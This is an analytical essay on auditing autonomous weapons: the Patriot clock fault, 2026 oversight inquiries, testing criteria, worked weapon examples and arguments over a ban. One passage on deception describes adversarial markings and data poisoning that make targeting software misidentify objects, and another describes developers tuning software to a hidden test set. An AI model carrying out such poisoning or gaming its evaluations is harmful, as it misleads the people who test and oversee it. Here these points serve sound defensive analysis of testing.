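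When a Patriot radar detects something that might be a Scud, its computer predicts where the object will be a moment later. The radar then searches only the range gate, a small region around that point. If the object turns up there, the computer treats it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time of the last detection, so the computer needs an accurate clock.

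The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by one-tenth to get seconds. But one-tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one-third has none in decimals (0.333...). The computer had room for only 24 bits, so it cut the number off, which made each tenth of a second about 0.000000095 seconds too short.

That is tiny, but the battery had been running for more than 100 hours. In 100 hours the clock counts 3.6 million tenths of a second, and 3.6 million times 0.000000095 is about 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels several hundred meters in that time. GAO calculated how the error grew:

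| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shifts in the last column are for a Scud moving at about 2,000 meters a second. Elsewhere GAO gives a speed of 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the final shift about 575 meters. The difference doesn't matter much here, because the system lost track of a target once the gate had shifted by half its width, which happened after about 20 hours.

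Two weeks before the attack, on February 11, the Army office that managed Patriot received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials could have worked out the 20-hour limit by simple multiplication, but they didn't, because they assumed that crews didn't run the system for that long. They released a software correction on February 16. On February 21, they warned crews that "very long run times" could cause a problem, but didn't say how long was too long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

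Turning the system off and on again would have reset the clock. It took 60 to 90 seconds.

The Army learned about the fault from Israel because Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots. The system had no built-in recorder, and US commanders had decided against portable ones because they feared the devices might shut the system down. That worry was reasonable during a war, but the decision left the people writing the software to guess, incorrectly, how soldiers were using the system.

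The auditors had very good access. They interviewed the officials who maintained the software and read the Army's analyses. They checked the Army's explanation against a description of the computer, the programs for tracking and engaging targets, and the individual machine instructions that caused the error. They redid the key calculations to make sure the correction worked. At the Army's test facility in Huntsville, Alabama, they shot down simulated Scuds to see how the system looked to its operators. The report lists three main contributors, one of them a computer scientist.

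However, the Army had already found the fault, its Patriot office had the code, and it mostly agreed with the auditors. The case is therefore better evidence that GAO can check an explanation than that it can find a fault the Pentagon wants to hide.

Auditors would have a harder time with a drone that recognizes targets by camera. Its software may contain no identifiable faulty instruction, because it was trained on examples. Auditors would need the exact version of the model that was running, a large set of test images that the manufacturer hadn't used in training, and a computer to run them on. They would also want the drone's log, which would show what the camera recorded and the software's confidence scores. If the drone exploded without transmitting its log, most of the evidence would be lost.

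### The inquiries of 2026

Senator Gallego's office (2026) published the letter in which he questioned the rushed revision of the directive. It asked Hegseth six things:

1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets?
2. Has the Pentagon assessed whether enemies want to use accidents with these weapons to get US forces expelled from allied countries? If so, Gallego wanted the assessment.
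3. How is the Pentagon balancing speed against the risk that an enemy will manipulate the weapons into killing troops or civilians?
4. What protects civilians in countries that host US forces?
5. Has the Pentagon told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and how often does it brief them?
6. Who is responsible for reducing civilian harm from these weapons, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group have staff for it?

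The second, fifth and sixth questions are the most useful because they call for a document, a yes or no, or confirmation of whether particular staff exist. The department could answer the others with general statements about its commitment to safety. None of the six is about how many weapons officials have approved. It is unclear whether Hegseth replied, and Gallego couldn't have forced him to.

On September 16, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. The commission, a bipartisan House body co-chaired by Democrat James McGovern and Republican Chris Smith, can't write legislation. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, none from the Pentagon or a weapons manufacturer. They came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a university ethics center and a governance institute.

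The commission therefore learned more from the hearing about the problem than about what the US military does. Anna Mysyshyn, the researcher who criticized approval buttons, asked whether one person watching several AI systems could notice a bad recommendation in time to stop it, according to Oliverio. She said AI in Ukraine had cut the time needed for some decisions from hours to minutes. Only the Pentagon could have told the commission how many systems one American operator watches.

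GAO got further with an audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, which examined how the Pentagon follows its own principles for responsible AI. The department told the auditors that it had 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, so it can evidently keep at least a rough inventory. The auditors also surveyed officials in charge of ten AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

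Ten projects are too few to represent all 378, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a memo and are looser than Directive 3000.09, so an official who ignored them may not have broken a rule. Still, "don't know" is a worrying answer about monitoring, because software that works well in testing can fail when its surroundings change. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to clarify responsibilities and deal with the staff shortage, but it hadn't carried them out by October 22, and GAO can't force it to.

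### Designing an investigation

A good investigation would start with information that the Pentagon has little excuse to withhold. The chair and senior minority member of an armed services committee could jointly ask for the section 1066 report, every waiver notice and any notice of a change to the directive. They could also tell the Pentagon and its main contractors to preserve test results and weapon logs, so that routine deletion doesn't destroy evidence while lawyers argue about access. At the same time, the senior minority member could ask GAO to begin an audit, which would continue even if the committee lost interest.

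The committee could then choose about six weapons and study them closely. Patriot, a ship's gun, an armed loitering drone, a counter-drone gun, a drone boat and a targeting program would cover most of the difficult cases. For each one, it should ask for:

- any record of the service's decision that the weapon did or didn't need senior review, and who made it;
- the full test reports, including failed runs, with the software version for each;
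- a list of every mode installed in the weapon, including modes that crews aren't supposed to use;
- logs showing how long crews used each mode, and how often they overruled the machine;
- the legal review, or at least the assumptions about targets and surroundings on which the lawyers relied;
- the training course and the date when someone last revised it, since the directive requires periodic reviews of training and doctrine, as the Congressional Research Service notes;
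- the contract terms on who may inspect the software and its training data.

Congress should also ask for the full inquiry into the Minab strike, including what the planners saw on their screens and when anyone last checked the information about the school.

Staff should interview engineers and operators before the committee questions senior officials. A test engineer can report that a drone failed in fog, and a sergeant can say whether crews read the warnings. Members could then ask Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, why he approved the drone or why he was never asked to. Owen West, who leads the team setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command, could explain who will be responsible for testing the weapons the command buys. Manufacturers should send both an executive and an engineer who knows the software.

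The committee should commission its own tests, through GAO or an independent laboratory with no stake in the weapon. One test should measure how often a drone mistakes civilian vehicles for targets. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 500, testers would need to show the drone about 1,500 civilian vehicles without it mistaking any of them for a target. These would have to include many types of vehicle, seen from different angles and in different weather, so a test range with 20 trucks would be far too limited.

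Testers should also jam the radio link halfway through an attack and record what the weapon does. An endurance run would be cheap and might catch another clock error. To test targeting software, they could give trained officers 200 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and vary the time officers had to check each one. If officers with five minutes caught most of the mistakes and officers with 30 seconds caught hardly any, the committee would have a strong reason to ask how much time real units get.

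The committee would have to keep details such as target profiles and radio frequencies secret. But every year it should publish how many weapons were approved, how many waivers were granted and for how long, how many semi-autonomous weapons contain an unused autonomous mode, and how many times a weapon attacked something its operator hadn't intended. It could usually publish the details of a fault once every unit had the fix, as GAO did with the Patriot's clock.

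## How to test whether a weapon leaves room for human judgment

Investigators who have obtained a weapon's manuals, logs and test reports still have to decide whether it meets the human-judgment standard, which has no pass mark. They can make the standard testable by splitting it into six questions about what people know and what they can do:

1. Does a person know what the target profile will match?
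2. Do firm limits on area and time apply to the attack?
3. Can the operator see enough to decide, and is there time to do so?
4. Can somebody stop the attack, and what happens if communications fail?
5. Does the weapon still behave as it did in testing?
6. Could investigators reconstruct an attack from the logs?

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 already sets rules on most of these points, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Auditors should examine the weapon with its crew and its planned use, since a gun that passes on the open ocean might fail in a harbor.

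### Knowing what the weapon will attack

A drone sent to destroy missile launchers will attack anything its software classifies as a launcher, which may include objects the commander did not intend to hit. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that seems to recognize stop signs but brakes for a certain shade of red. Testers who showed it only stop signs and empty roads would never notice. An audit therefore needs test results for lookalikes, such as fuel trucks, cranes and burned-out launchers.

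Operators also need to know about these mistakes. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), testers evaluate how well users can predict a system's actions, including outside its expected conditions. Testers could measure this cheaply by showing trained operators 100 recorded scenes, asking what the weapon would attack in each, and then running the software on the same scenes. If the operators do little better than chance, they can't make an informed decision to launch, however good the software is.

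Even when targeting software is good, most of the objects it flags can be false alarms if targets are rare. Suppose one object in 1,000 is a valid target, and the software finds 95% of targets but wrongly flags 1% of everything else. In an area with 100,000 objects, it would flag about 95 targets and 999 other objects, so about 91% of its flags would be wrong.

| | Objects | Flagged as targets |
|---|---|---|
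| Valid targets | 100 | 95 |
| Everything else | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 objects the software flagged are targets, or about 9%. A weapon that attacked everything it flagged would hit more than ten non-targets for each target.

This software scores very differently on the manual's basic measures. It finds 95% of real targets (recall) and classifies 99% of all objects correctly (accuracy), but only 9% of the objects it flags are targets (precision). A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy, even though software that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

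To raise the precision to 95%, engineers would have to cut false flags from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 20,000, which might be impossible. A commander could raise it to 91% with the same software by using the weapon only where one object in ten is a valid target. Auditors should therefore ask for the precision in the places where the military plans to use the weapon, and for the evidence behind the military's estimate of how many objects there will not be valid targets.

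### Limits on area and time

An enemy will probably interfere with satellite navigation, so testers should feed the weapon false navigation signals and see whether it stops or keeps searching for targets in the wrong place.

The guidebook recommends runtime assurance, in which a separate, simpler program monitors the complicated one and can override it. The monitor might disarm the warhead after 30 minutes or whenever the drone crosses a boundary. Testers can check the monitor much more thoroughly than image-recognition software because it does so little. But it needs its own reliable source of position data. It also can't easily enforce a rule like "don't attack near civilians", because it would have to recognize civilians, which would require the same kind of hard-to-test software.

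The limits also have to match what the commander knows. A drone might stay inside a 50-square-mile box for six hours, but if the commander has only day-old photographs of a tenth of it, nobody has made a judgment about most of the area.

### Seeing enough, in time

If one operator has to approve 40 engagements in ten minutes, each gets an average of 15 seconds, including the time to open the picture, read the details and press the button. Targets rarely arrive evenly. If 20 appear in the first two minutes, the operator has six seconds for each.

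Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the law to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defenses. This operator would meet that minimum even during the rush, but might still know nothing about who was in the building. The group agrees that time alone isn't enough, so it also asks for training, better displays and commanders who expect operators to question the machine.

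Auditors could measure how long a proper check takes by giving crews recommendations with planted errors and no time limit. If a check took a minute, one operator could approve only ten engagements in ten minutes, and a unit that wanted 40 in that time would need four operators. Auditors should then repeat the test with tired crews who are also answering the radio.

The guidebook acknowledges that the Pentagon's models and measures for teams of people and autonomous machines "are not yet comprehensive or mature". It also doesn't cover decision aids that take no physical action, such as software that only gives an officer a list of targets. The 2024 manual is broader and calls for testing users' workload and whether they can recognize and react to unexpected behavior.

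If an attack is too fast for anyone to intervene, auditors should examine the decision to launch or switch on the weapon instead. They should find out what the commander could see at that point, how old the information was, and how long the commander had to consider it.

### Stopping the attack

Testers can measure how late a stop button can still prevent a strike. Suppose an operator takes two seconds to react to a bus driving into view, the radio link adds one second, and the drone needs two seconds to pull out of its dive. The operator can then prevent the strike only if the bus appears at least five seconds before impact. If the drone's final dive lasts four seconds, the operator cannot save a bus that appears after the dive has begun.

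Testers should also check how many weapons one person can stop. An operator supervising 12 drones may notice a problem with one but spend several seconds working out which button stops it.

If communications fail, the weapon might continue, circle, return or disarm itself. Continuing can be acceptable if the operator has already chosen the target and the weapon is still following it. It is much harder to justify if the commander approved the attack assuming somebody would be watching. In that case, jamming the link removes a safeguard just when an enemy is also trying hardest to confuse the weapon.

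### Changes after testing

A drone's software can differ from what testers approved, even if nobody means to evade the rules. Engineers may compress a model to fit a small computer, which can change its behavior. According to the Department of Defense's manual, training a model repeatedly on the same data can also produce different versions. Auditors should check that the file in the weapon is exactly the one that passed testing.

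A model that keeps learning in the field is harder to audit because test results describe it only as it was when tested. In a hypothetical example from the Department of Defense's guidebook, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which could affect later missions across brown ground. The guidebook also warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning replaces nearly all of the original training. A similar change in a weapon might lead it to attack targets that nobody had approved.

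When a weapon's operating state changes, for example because of machine learning, the directive requires new tests only "as directed by" DOT&E, which has lost staff. The Congressional Research Service slightly overstates this rule by describing the tests as required after any such change.

The 2024 manual also leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. A drone that learned its tactics this way would still have to meet the directive's testing requirements, but its testers would have less official guidance.

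Crews sometimes use an unmodified weapon in new ways. The guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb meant for fixed targets such as buildings until crews worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. That adaptation was useful, and people guided the bomb. A crew improvising with an autonomous drone might send it into conditions nobody had tested, with no one on board to notice the difference. Auditors should therefore read the manual and also ask crews how they actually use the weapon.

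### Reconstructing an attack

The guidebook recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which means recording what the system sensed, how it interpreted the scene and why it acted. Engineers could then tell whether a mistake came from a coding error, poor training data or a faulty sensor, which they can't do from a log that records only the time and place of each strike.

Auditors could test the logs by staging a failure and giving the records to engineers who didn't see it. If the engineers can't explain what happened, investigators probably won't be able to explain a real accident either.

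A drone could transmit a last image, a confidence score and its software version before it explodes. If the enemy jams the link, investigators would have to rely on the launch order and a saved copy of the software, which they could run on images of similar scenes. That evidence would be weaker but still useful.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a weapon attacks something it shouldn't in one trial out of 1,000. The chance that it gets through 3,000 independent trials without a failure is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. Testers who see no failures in about 3,000 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If they see one failure, they need about 4,700 trials for the same confidence.

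Making the trials independent is the difficult part. Three thousand video frames of one truck amount to little more than one trial, because software that recognizes the truck in one frame will probably recognize it in the next. At 20 independent trials a day, 3,000 would take 150 days, and a major software update on day 100 would make the earlier results much less useful.

Simulations can run thousands of trials overnight, but success in simulation doesn't show that the real weapon will perform the same way. For example, a simulated drone might recognize trucks in fog when the real one doesn't, and more simulated trials wouldn't reveal the difference. Testers should therefore run some of the same scenarios with real equipment and compare the results.

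### Why combat is different

Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the conditions a weapon could face. The guidebook estimates that the combinations of weather, terrain, clutter, enemy actions and friendly forces could easily number in the billions to trillions. Ten factors with ten settings each would give 10 billion. Testers therefore have to look for the conditions in which the weapon starts to fail, and commanders have to avoid using it in or near those conditions.

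The 2024 manual sensibly requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that developers never see, including examples unlike those in the training data. But if developers submit 50 versions and learn each score, they can gradually tune the software to the hidden test. Auditors should ask how often anyone has used the data and when testers last replaced it.

A system can also score well on a test that measures the wrong thing. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that technical measures of a system's performance may not correspond directly to how it performs in operations. For example, a drone that recognizes 97% of launchers in clear photographs is no use if dust covers its lens after ten minutes.

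*Deception.* An enemy will try to fool the weapon's software. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes experiments in which a few pieces of tape on a stop sign made image-recognition software confidently classify it as a speed limit sign. It also warns of data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the training data so that the software learns to misidentify certain objects. The weapon could still pass ordinary tests, because the error might appear only when a particular marking is in view.

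The road-sign experiments prove the weakness is real, but they don't show how often a military seeker would make such mistakes. A weapon that combines a camera with radar and heat sensors should be harder to fool. But people may not need to know anything about machine learning to fool a recognizer. The defense analyst Paul Scharre has described a test in which a robot failed to detect any of the eight Marines who tried to approach it, even though engineers had spent days training it to detect people. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, and another disguised himself as a fir tree.

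Americans for Responsible Innovation concludes that people should stay involved because they can recognize tricks that algorithms miss. A person would certainly notice a walking cardboard box, but armies have fooled human pilots with inflatable and wooden tanks for decades. People and software tend to fall for different tricks, so using both should catch more of them, provided the person sees the original picture and not just a label like "tank, 98%".

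*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examines a hypothetical program that buys AI targeting software through the Pentagon's software acquisition route. It finds that Pentagon guidance as a whole explicitly covers AI testing, but that the core documents are less specific about how to decide whether software with variable results is acceptable and how to test it when conditions change. Supplemental guidance provides those details, so auditors should check that the program used it.

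Independent test results may not exist for many new weapons. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts using the "middle tier" route, which is designed to field equipment quickly. DOT&E staff told GAO (2026) that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. This concern doesn't prove that they have done so, but auditors shouldn't assume that a weapon passed an independent test just because it is in service.

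Outsiders have also lost easy access to older test results. DOT&E removed all its public reports from its website, and in August 2026 two senior Democrats on military subcommittees demanded an explanation, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). POGO, a government watchdog group, has archived the office's annual reports and oversight lists. Auditors can use the archive to see which weapons DOT&E examined in earlier years, then ask the Pentagon for the full test data.

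### Which failures should disqualify a weapon

Some faults are tolerable if commanders can keep the weapon away from situations in which it fails. A drone that mistakes tractors for tanks might be acceptable in a desert without farms. But such a limit works only if commanders can tell during a battle whether they are obeying it. A rule to use the weapon only where there are no civilians gives little protection if nobody can see inside the houses.

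| Question | Limit the weapon's use if | Reject the weapon if |
|---|---|---|
| What will it attack? | It confuses targets with objects that commanders can reliably avoid | Operators can't predict its choices, or a lawful attack depends on facts that neither they nor its sensors can detect |
| Do limits on area and time apply? | It keeps to them only in conditions that commanders can recognize | It can keep attacking after it reaches them |
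| Can the operator see enough, in time? | Crews catch errors when they have fewer targets to check | Safety depends on approvals that crews can't check at any realistic pace |
| Can somebody stop it? | The link may fail, but the commander can judge the whole attack in advance | Safety depends on a stop order that may not arrive |
| Does it behave as tested? | An update works in some conditions and lacks tests in others | It can change its own target profile after approval |
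| Do the logs explain attacks? | The weapon destroys some data, but launch records and a copy of the software survive | Investigators can't establish its mode, software version or orders |

A weapon should have to pass every part of the test. Officials shouldn't average the scores, because excellent logs don't make up for a drone that goes outside its boundaries.

Officials will also have to decide what to do when evidence is missing. For a new weapon, the sensible rule is to wait for the evidence, because otherwise a service could do better by skipping a test than by failing it. Withdrawing a weapon that already protects ships or bases could get people killed, so officials should restrict it to its best-understood uses and set a deadline for the missing tests.

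### A ship's close-in defense

The first example is a gun like Phalanx, in automatic mode, with a sailor at the console. Its target profile is fairly easy to understand: fast objects heading toward the ship. Few civilian objects fit it, but friendly aircraft and decoys can. In 1991 a frigate's Phalanx fired at chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips, and hit the battleship USS Missouri.

The gun's short range limits the area it can fire on, and the captain can limit how long it operates. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers the last mile in about five seconds, so most of the judgment has to come before the captain switches the gun to automatic. The sailor who can stop the gun is aboard the ship, so the stop order doesn't depend on a radio link that an enemy could jam.

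This gun should pass the audit if captains follow written limits on when and for how long they use automatic mode. The audit would also require tests with chaff and friendly aircraft after every major software update.

### An anti-ship missile searching the open sea

The second example is a hypothetical missile that flies to a patch of sea, searches for half an hour for one type of enemy destroyer and attacks the first match. It has no radio link. Its seeker finds 95% of these destroyers and wrongly flags 1% of other ships as matches.

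Over many searches of an area containing one destroyer and four merchant ships, about 96% of the seeker's flags would be correct. In a strait with one destroyer and 200 other vessels, only about 32% would be correct. Using the missile could therefore be acceptable in the first area but reckless in the strait.

Ships also move. If the commander's information on shipping is an hour old when a half-hour search begins, a merchant ship traveling at 20 knots could have covered 30 nautical miles by the end of the search. The commander would need to know that no merchant ships were within 30 nautical miles of the search area when the information was collected, or else track the nearby ones. Auditors can check this margin, which must be wider if the information is older or the search is longer.

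Testers should also send the missile to search an area with no destroyer in it. Some software picks the best match available, so it might attack the freighter that looks most like a destroyer. A safe missile must be able to determine that no target is present, disarm itself and fall into the sea.

The missile destroys its recorder, so the launching ship should keep the orders, its record of nearby shipping and a copy of the software. With good test results, the missile could pass the test for short searches of nearly empty water. It should fail for busy shipping lanes unless it also checks for a military radar signal. The enemy could switch the radar off, which would protect the destroyer without putting the freighters in more danger.

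### A loitering munition that attacks people by appearance

The third example is a hypothetical drone that circles over a town and attacks people who look like enemy fighters. Its target profile might include a uniform, a rifle or a way of moving.

If ten of the town's 10,000 people are fighters, and the drone's software is as accurate as in the earlier example, it would flag nine or ten fighters and about 100 other people. A modestly better camera would not fix this, because fighters are such a small share of the population.

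Appearance doesn't establish whether an attack is lawful. A person with a rifle may be a police officer or a farmer, and a person in uniform may be a medic. A soldier who was a lawful target a minute ago may now be unconscious or trying to surrender. Fighters can change their clothes once they learn how the drone identifies targets. Civilians may not know that carrying a shovel at a certain angle is dangerous.

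The most favorable situation for this drone is an isolated trench that contains only enemy soldiers. The commander could then be fairly sure that it wouldn't hit civilians. But after launch, the soldiers might surrender or be too badly wounded to fight, and the commander can't judge that in advance. Engineers could train the software to recognize raised hands, but a soldier with a broken arm can't raise both. Enemy soldiers might also fake surrender to get past the drone, which would give the military a reason to make the software accept fewer gestures as surrender.

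This drone should fail the test if no person is watching, even in the trench, because whether an attack is lawful depends on facts that the drone can't reliably detect and nobody else is in a position to notice. Adding a video link and an operator who selects each person to attack would make it a semi-autonomous weapon. It could then pass, but only if the picture was good enough to distinguish a fighter from a medic, the operator had time to look, and the drone broke off the attack when the link failed.

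### Would the audit favor old weapons?

Manufacturers might object that Phalanx has a firing record going back decades, while a new drone has none. Requiring thousands of trials could keep a safer weapon out of service. The directive also excludes unguided munitions, so an artillery unit can shell a hillside without proving that its shells can distinguish tanks from ambulances.

An artillery commander knows that shells can't distinguish an ambulance from a military target, so the commander has to judge everything on the hillside. A commander who sends a drone to the same hillside relies on a claim that its software will spare the ambulance. That claim needs evidence, because a commander who believes it may attack with more civilians in the area.

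Auditors should record what the military would use instead of the weapon. If the realistic alternative to a drone is a heavy barrage, that could justify fielding the drone early for a few well-tested uses, but not using it in a town where the military would otherwise hold fire.

Old weapons could also fail the test. The Patriot batteries of 1991 would have failed the question about logs because they had no built-in recorders. New weapons have an advantage because engineers can include recorders and monitoring software from the start instead of adding them to 30-year-old equipment.

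### Would people fail it too?

People misidentify targets, as the Vincennes crew did, and no one requires a soldier to complete 3,000 trials without a mistake. It would be odd to reject a machine for errors that people make more often. The Department of Defense suggests benchmarking autonomous systems against the standards for trained human operators, and auditors could do this by testing crews and software on the same scenes under the same conditions.

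The average error rate matters, but so does whether the weapons all make the same errors. Ten soldiers will usually make somewhat different mistakes, while 500 drones with the same software have the same blind spots. If an enemy finds a pattern that makes one drone attack an ambulance, it may work on all 500.

If crews do badly, the remedy depends on the reason. A crew that misses errors with 15 seconds per target may catch them with 60 seconds, in which case the unit needs more people or fewer targets. If crews with good displays still recognize incoming missiles less reliably than the gun does, the Navy should let the gun choose which missiles to shoot at and leave the captain to decide when to switch it on.

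Testing whether a machine recognizes tanks better than people do measures only recognition. Somebody would still have to judge whether each attack was proportionate.

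## Arguments for and against prohibiting autonomous weapons

If one weapon fails an audit, the Pentagon can fix, restrict or withdraw it. Congress would need a broader argument to prohibit a whole class, including weapons nobody has built yet. Opponents of autonomous weapons usually make one of five arguments: that the weapons break the law of war, that nobody can be held responsible for what they do, that they violate human dignity, that they are unreliable, or that they make the world more dangerous. These arguments apply to different weapons, and some would justify only a pause.

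### The legal argument

In its simplest form, the legal argument has three premises:

1. An attack is lawful only if somebody has judged it to be lawful in its particular circumstances.
2. A person has to make that judgment, because the law of war binds people and not machines.
3. Nobody can make it for an autonomous weapon, because nobody knows in advance what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

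If this argument is right, every attack with an autonomous weapon is unlawful. The most detailed treatment is *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war. The paper accepts most of the argument but does not draw that conclusion.

Few lawyers would dispute the first premise. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he plans to sell them, soldiers may not attack him as a fighter. If he is taking them to the enemy, soldiers may attack him while he does so. A drone's camera would show the same man carrying the same weapons in either case.

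The US government accepts most of the second premise too. In a 2017 paper for the Geneva talks, it said that individual human beings must ensure that attacks comply with the law. Critics argue that a machine shouldn't choose targets because it can't make legal judgments. The government disagrees, arguing that the machine doesn't have to make them because the person who uses it already has. Homing missiles, for example, have never had to work out whether their targets were lawful.

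Some military lawyers go further and argue that the rules require a certain analysis, and that a good enough machine could do it. The advocacy group Article 36 told a 2015 meeting that a machine's calculations aren't equivalent to human deliberation. SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that some governments take a middle position, in which people may use autonomous functions to help with these judgments, but only within limits.

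The third premise is the weakest. During the Second World War, US aircraft dropped a torpedo nicknamed Fido that homed in on the noise of a submarine. CNAS (2021) counts it among the early "fire-and-forget" weapons. The crew couldn't call it back, but they exercised judgment before dropping it. They had usually just watched a submarine dive and could see whether ships were nearby. Pilots who use anti-radar missiles also exercise judgment before firing, although ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* points out that the radar might turn out to be on top of a school.

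The ICRC accepts that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, so the commander can judge the attack at that point. But the judgment has to cover "any and all possible strikes" over the whole area and period in which the weapon operates, including changes the commander could reasonably foresee. The torpedo's crew could make that judgment because the torpedo ran for only a few minutes and had very little to hit except the submarine.

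A commander's judgment at launch that a strike is lawful becomes less reliable with time. Suppose that each minute there is a 1% chance of a change that would make the strike unlawful, such as a bus parking beside the target. The judgment has a 95% chance of still being right after five minutes (0.99 to the power of 5), but only a 30% chance after two hours. Real situations don't change at a steady rate, but a judgment that is reliable enough for a torpedo may be far too unreliable for a drone that searches a town all afternoon.

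The military value of a target can also change. Suppose a commander launches six drones at enemy radars to clear a path for bombers. If the bombers turn back, destroying the last radar gains much less, and the civilian deaths that the commander was prepared to risk for it may now be excessive.

The third premise is therefore true of some weapons and false of others. As the ICRC told the UN secretary-general in 2024, the law does not prohibit all autonomous weapons in all circumstances, but it requires human control over a weapon's effects in a specific attack. A tank or warship is nearly always a lawful target, but an ordinary truck is one only while the enemy is using it. A commander launching a drone can't know whether the truck it finds two hours later will be carrying soldiers or refugees.

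People are the hardest targets to judge in advance. To a sensor, a soldier bending to lay down a rifle can look much like one about to raise it to fire. Even governments disagree about white flags, which France and Belgium treat as surrender and the United States and Canada treat as a request to talk. The ICRC says that sending a large swarm that can't recognize surrender could amount to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which is a war crime.

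The ICRC also says that using a weapon whose behavior nobody can understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing". A later statement, ICRC (2026), singles out weapons that can change through machine learning after activation. The ICRC is right to require prediction, but requiring an explanation seems too strict. A gunner can't explain why one shell landed ten meters left of another, but knows roughly how widely shells scatter. If testers had measured a drone's mistakes equally well, a commander could use it responsibly without knowing how its software recognized tanks. An explanation would mostly help the commander judge whether the test results still applied in a new place.

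Major Bryan Jack, an Army lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS* that existing law is enough even for "imperfect" autonomous weapons, because states have generally used them without breaking it. His evidence is fairly weak. One of his examples is the Kargu-2 drone in Libya, and nobody has publicly established what it did. Still, a ban needs to add something to existing law. Its main advantage would be stopping a weapon before anyone builds it, whereas prosecutors enforcing the general rules must prove what a particular commander knew at the time of an attack.

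### The responsibility argument

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, asks readers to imagine an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A person who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whom to try instead. He argues roughly as follows:

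1. Fighting justly requires that somebody can bear responsibility for the deaths.
2. If a weapon is autonomous enough, it is unfair to hold the programmers or the commander responsible, and pointless to hold the machine responsible.
3. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

The programmers may have warned the military about the weapon's limits, and they can't predict everything a learning machine will do. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do. A commander who fires a shell accepts the risk that it will land in the wrong place, and is normally responsible if it does. But Sparrow thinks it is unfair to hold the commander responsible once a weapon really chooses its own targets. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. If engineers built one that could, it would be a moral person, so sending it to die in place of a soldier would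 only replace one person's death with another's.

Sparrow's closest comparison is with child soldiers, who can make decisions but aren't fully responsible for them. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison against him. They argue that the adults who arm children are clearly responsible for the killings that follow, and that Joseph Kony was responsible for killings by the children his Lord's Resistance Army abducted. Similarly, someone who gives a learner driver the keys and lets them drive off alone is responsible for the crash. This is a good reply, because handing over the keys is worse when the driver is less competent.

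The usual legal reply is command responsibility, the rule that commanders are liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The rule doesn't fit drones very well, because a drone can't commit a crime. It's simpler to hold commanders responsible for their own decision to launch the drone, as the US government proposed in 2017.

However, that approach also leaves some deaths for which nobody is at fault. According to the same US paper, accidents and malfunctions don't violate the law of war "even if civilians are killed or injured", and investigators must judge commanders on the information they had at the time. A commander who relied on honest test results would therefore have done nothing wrong if the drone hit an ambulance.

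Simpson and Müller accept that sometimes nobody is to blame when a weapon hits the wrong target. They compare the weapon to a bridge that was built to a sensible standard but collapses after the heaviest rain in 300 years. If officials approve a drone knowing that one attack in 1,000 will hit the wrong target, they should expect about five such errors in 5,000 attacks, and there may be nobody to blame for any of them. But unlike the people who use a bridge, a family living beside a drone's target bears the risk without benefiting. Simpson and Müller therefore think the main question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, and they want governments to regulate its design.

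Human decisions can also leave nobody responsible for a wrongful death. For example, senior officers concluded that the captain of the Vincennes had acted reasonably. If the first premise required someone to be responsible for every wrongful death, it would rule out most wars, regardless of the weapons used. Sparrow allows for occasional accidents and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

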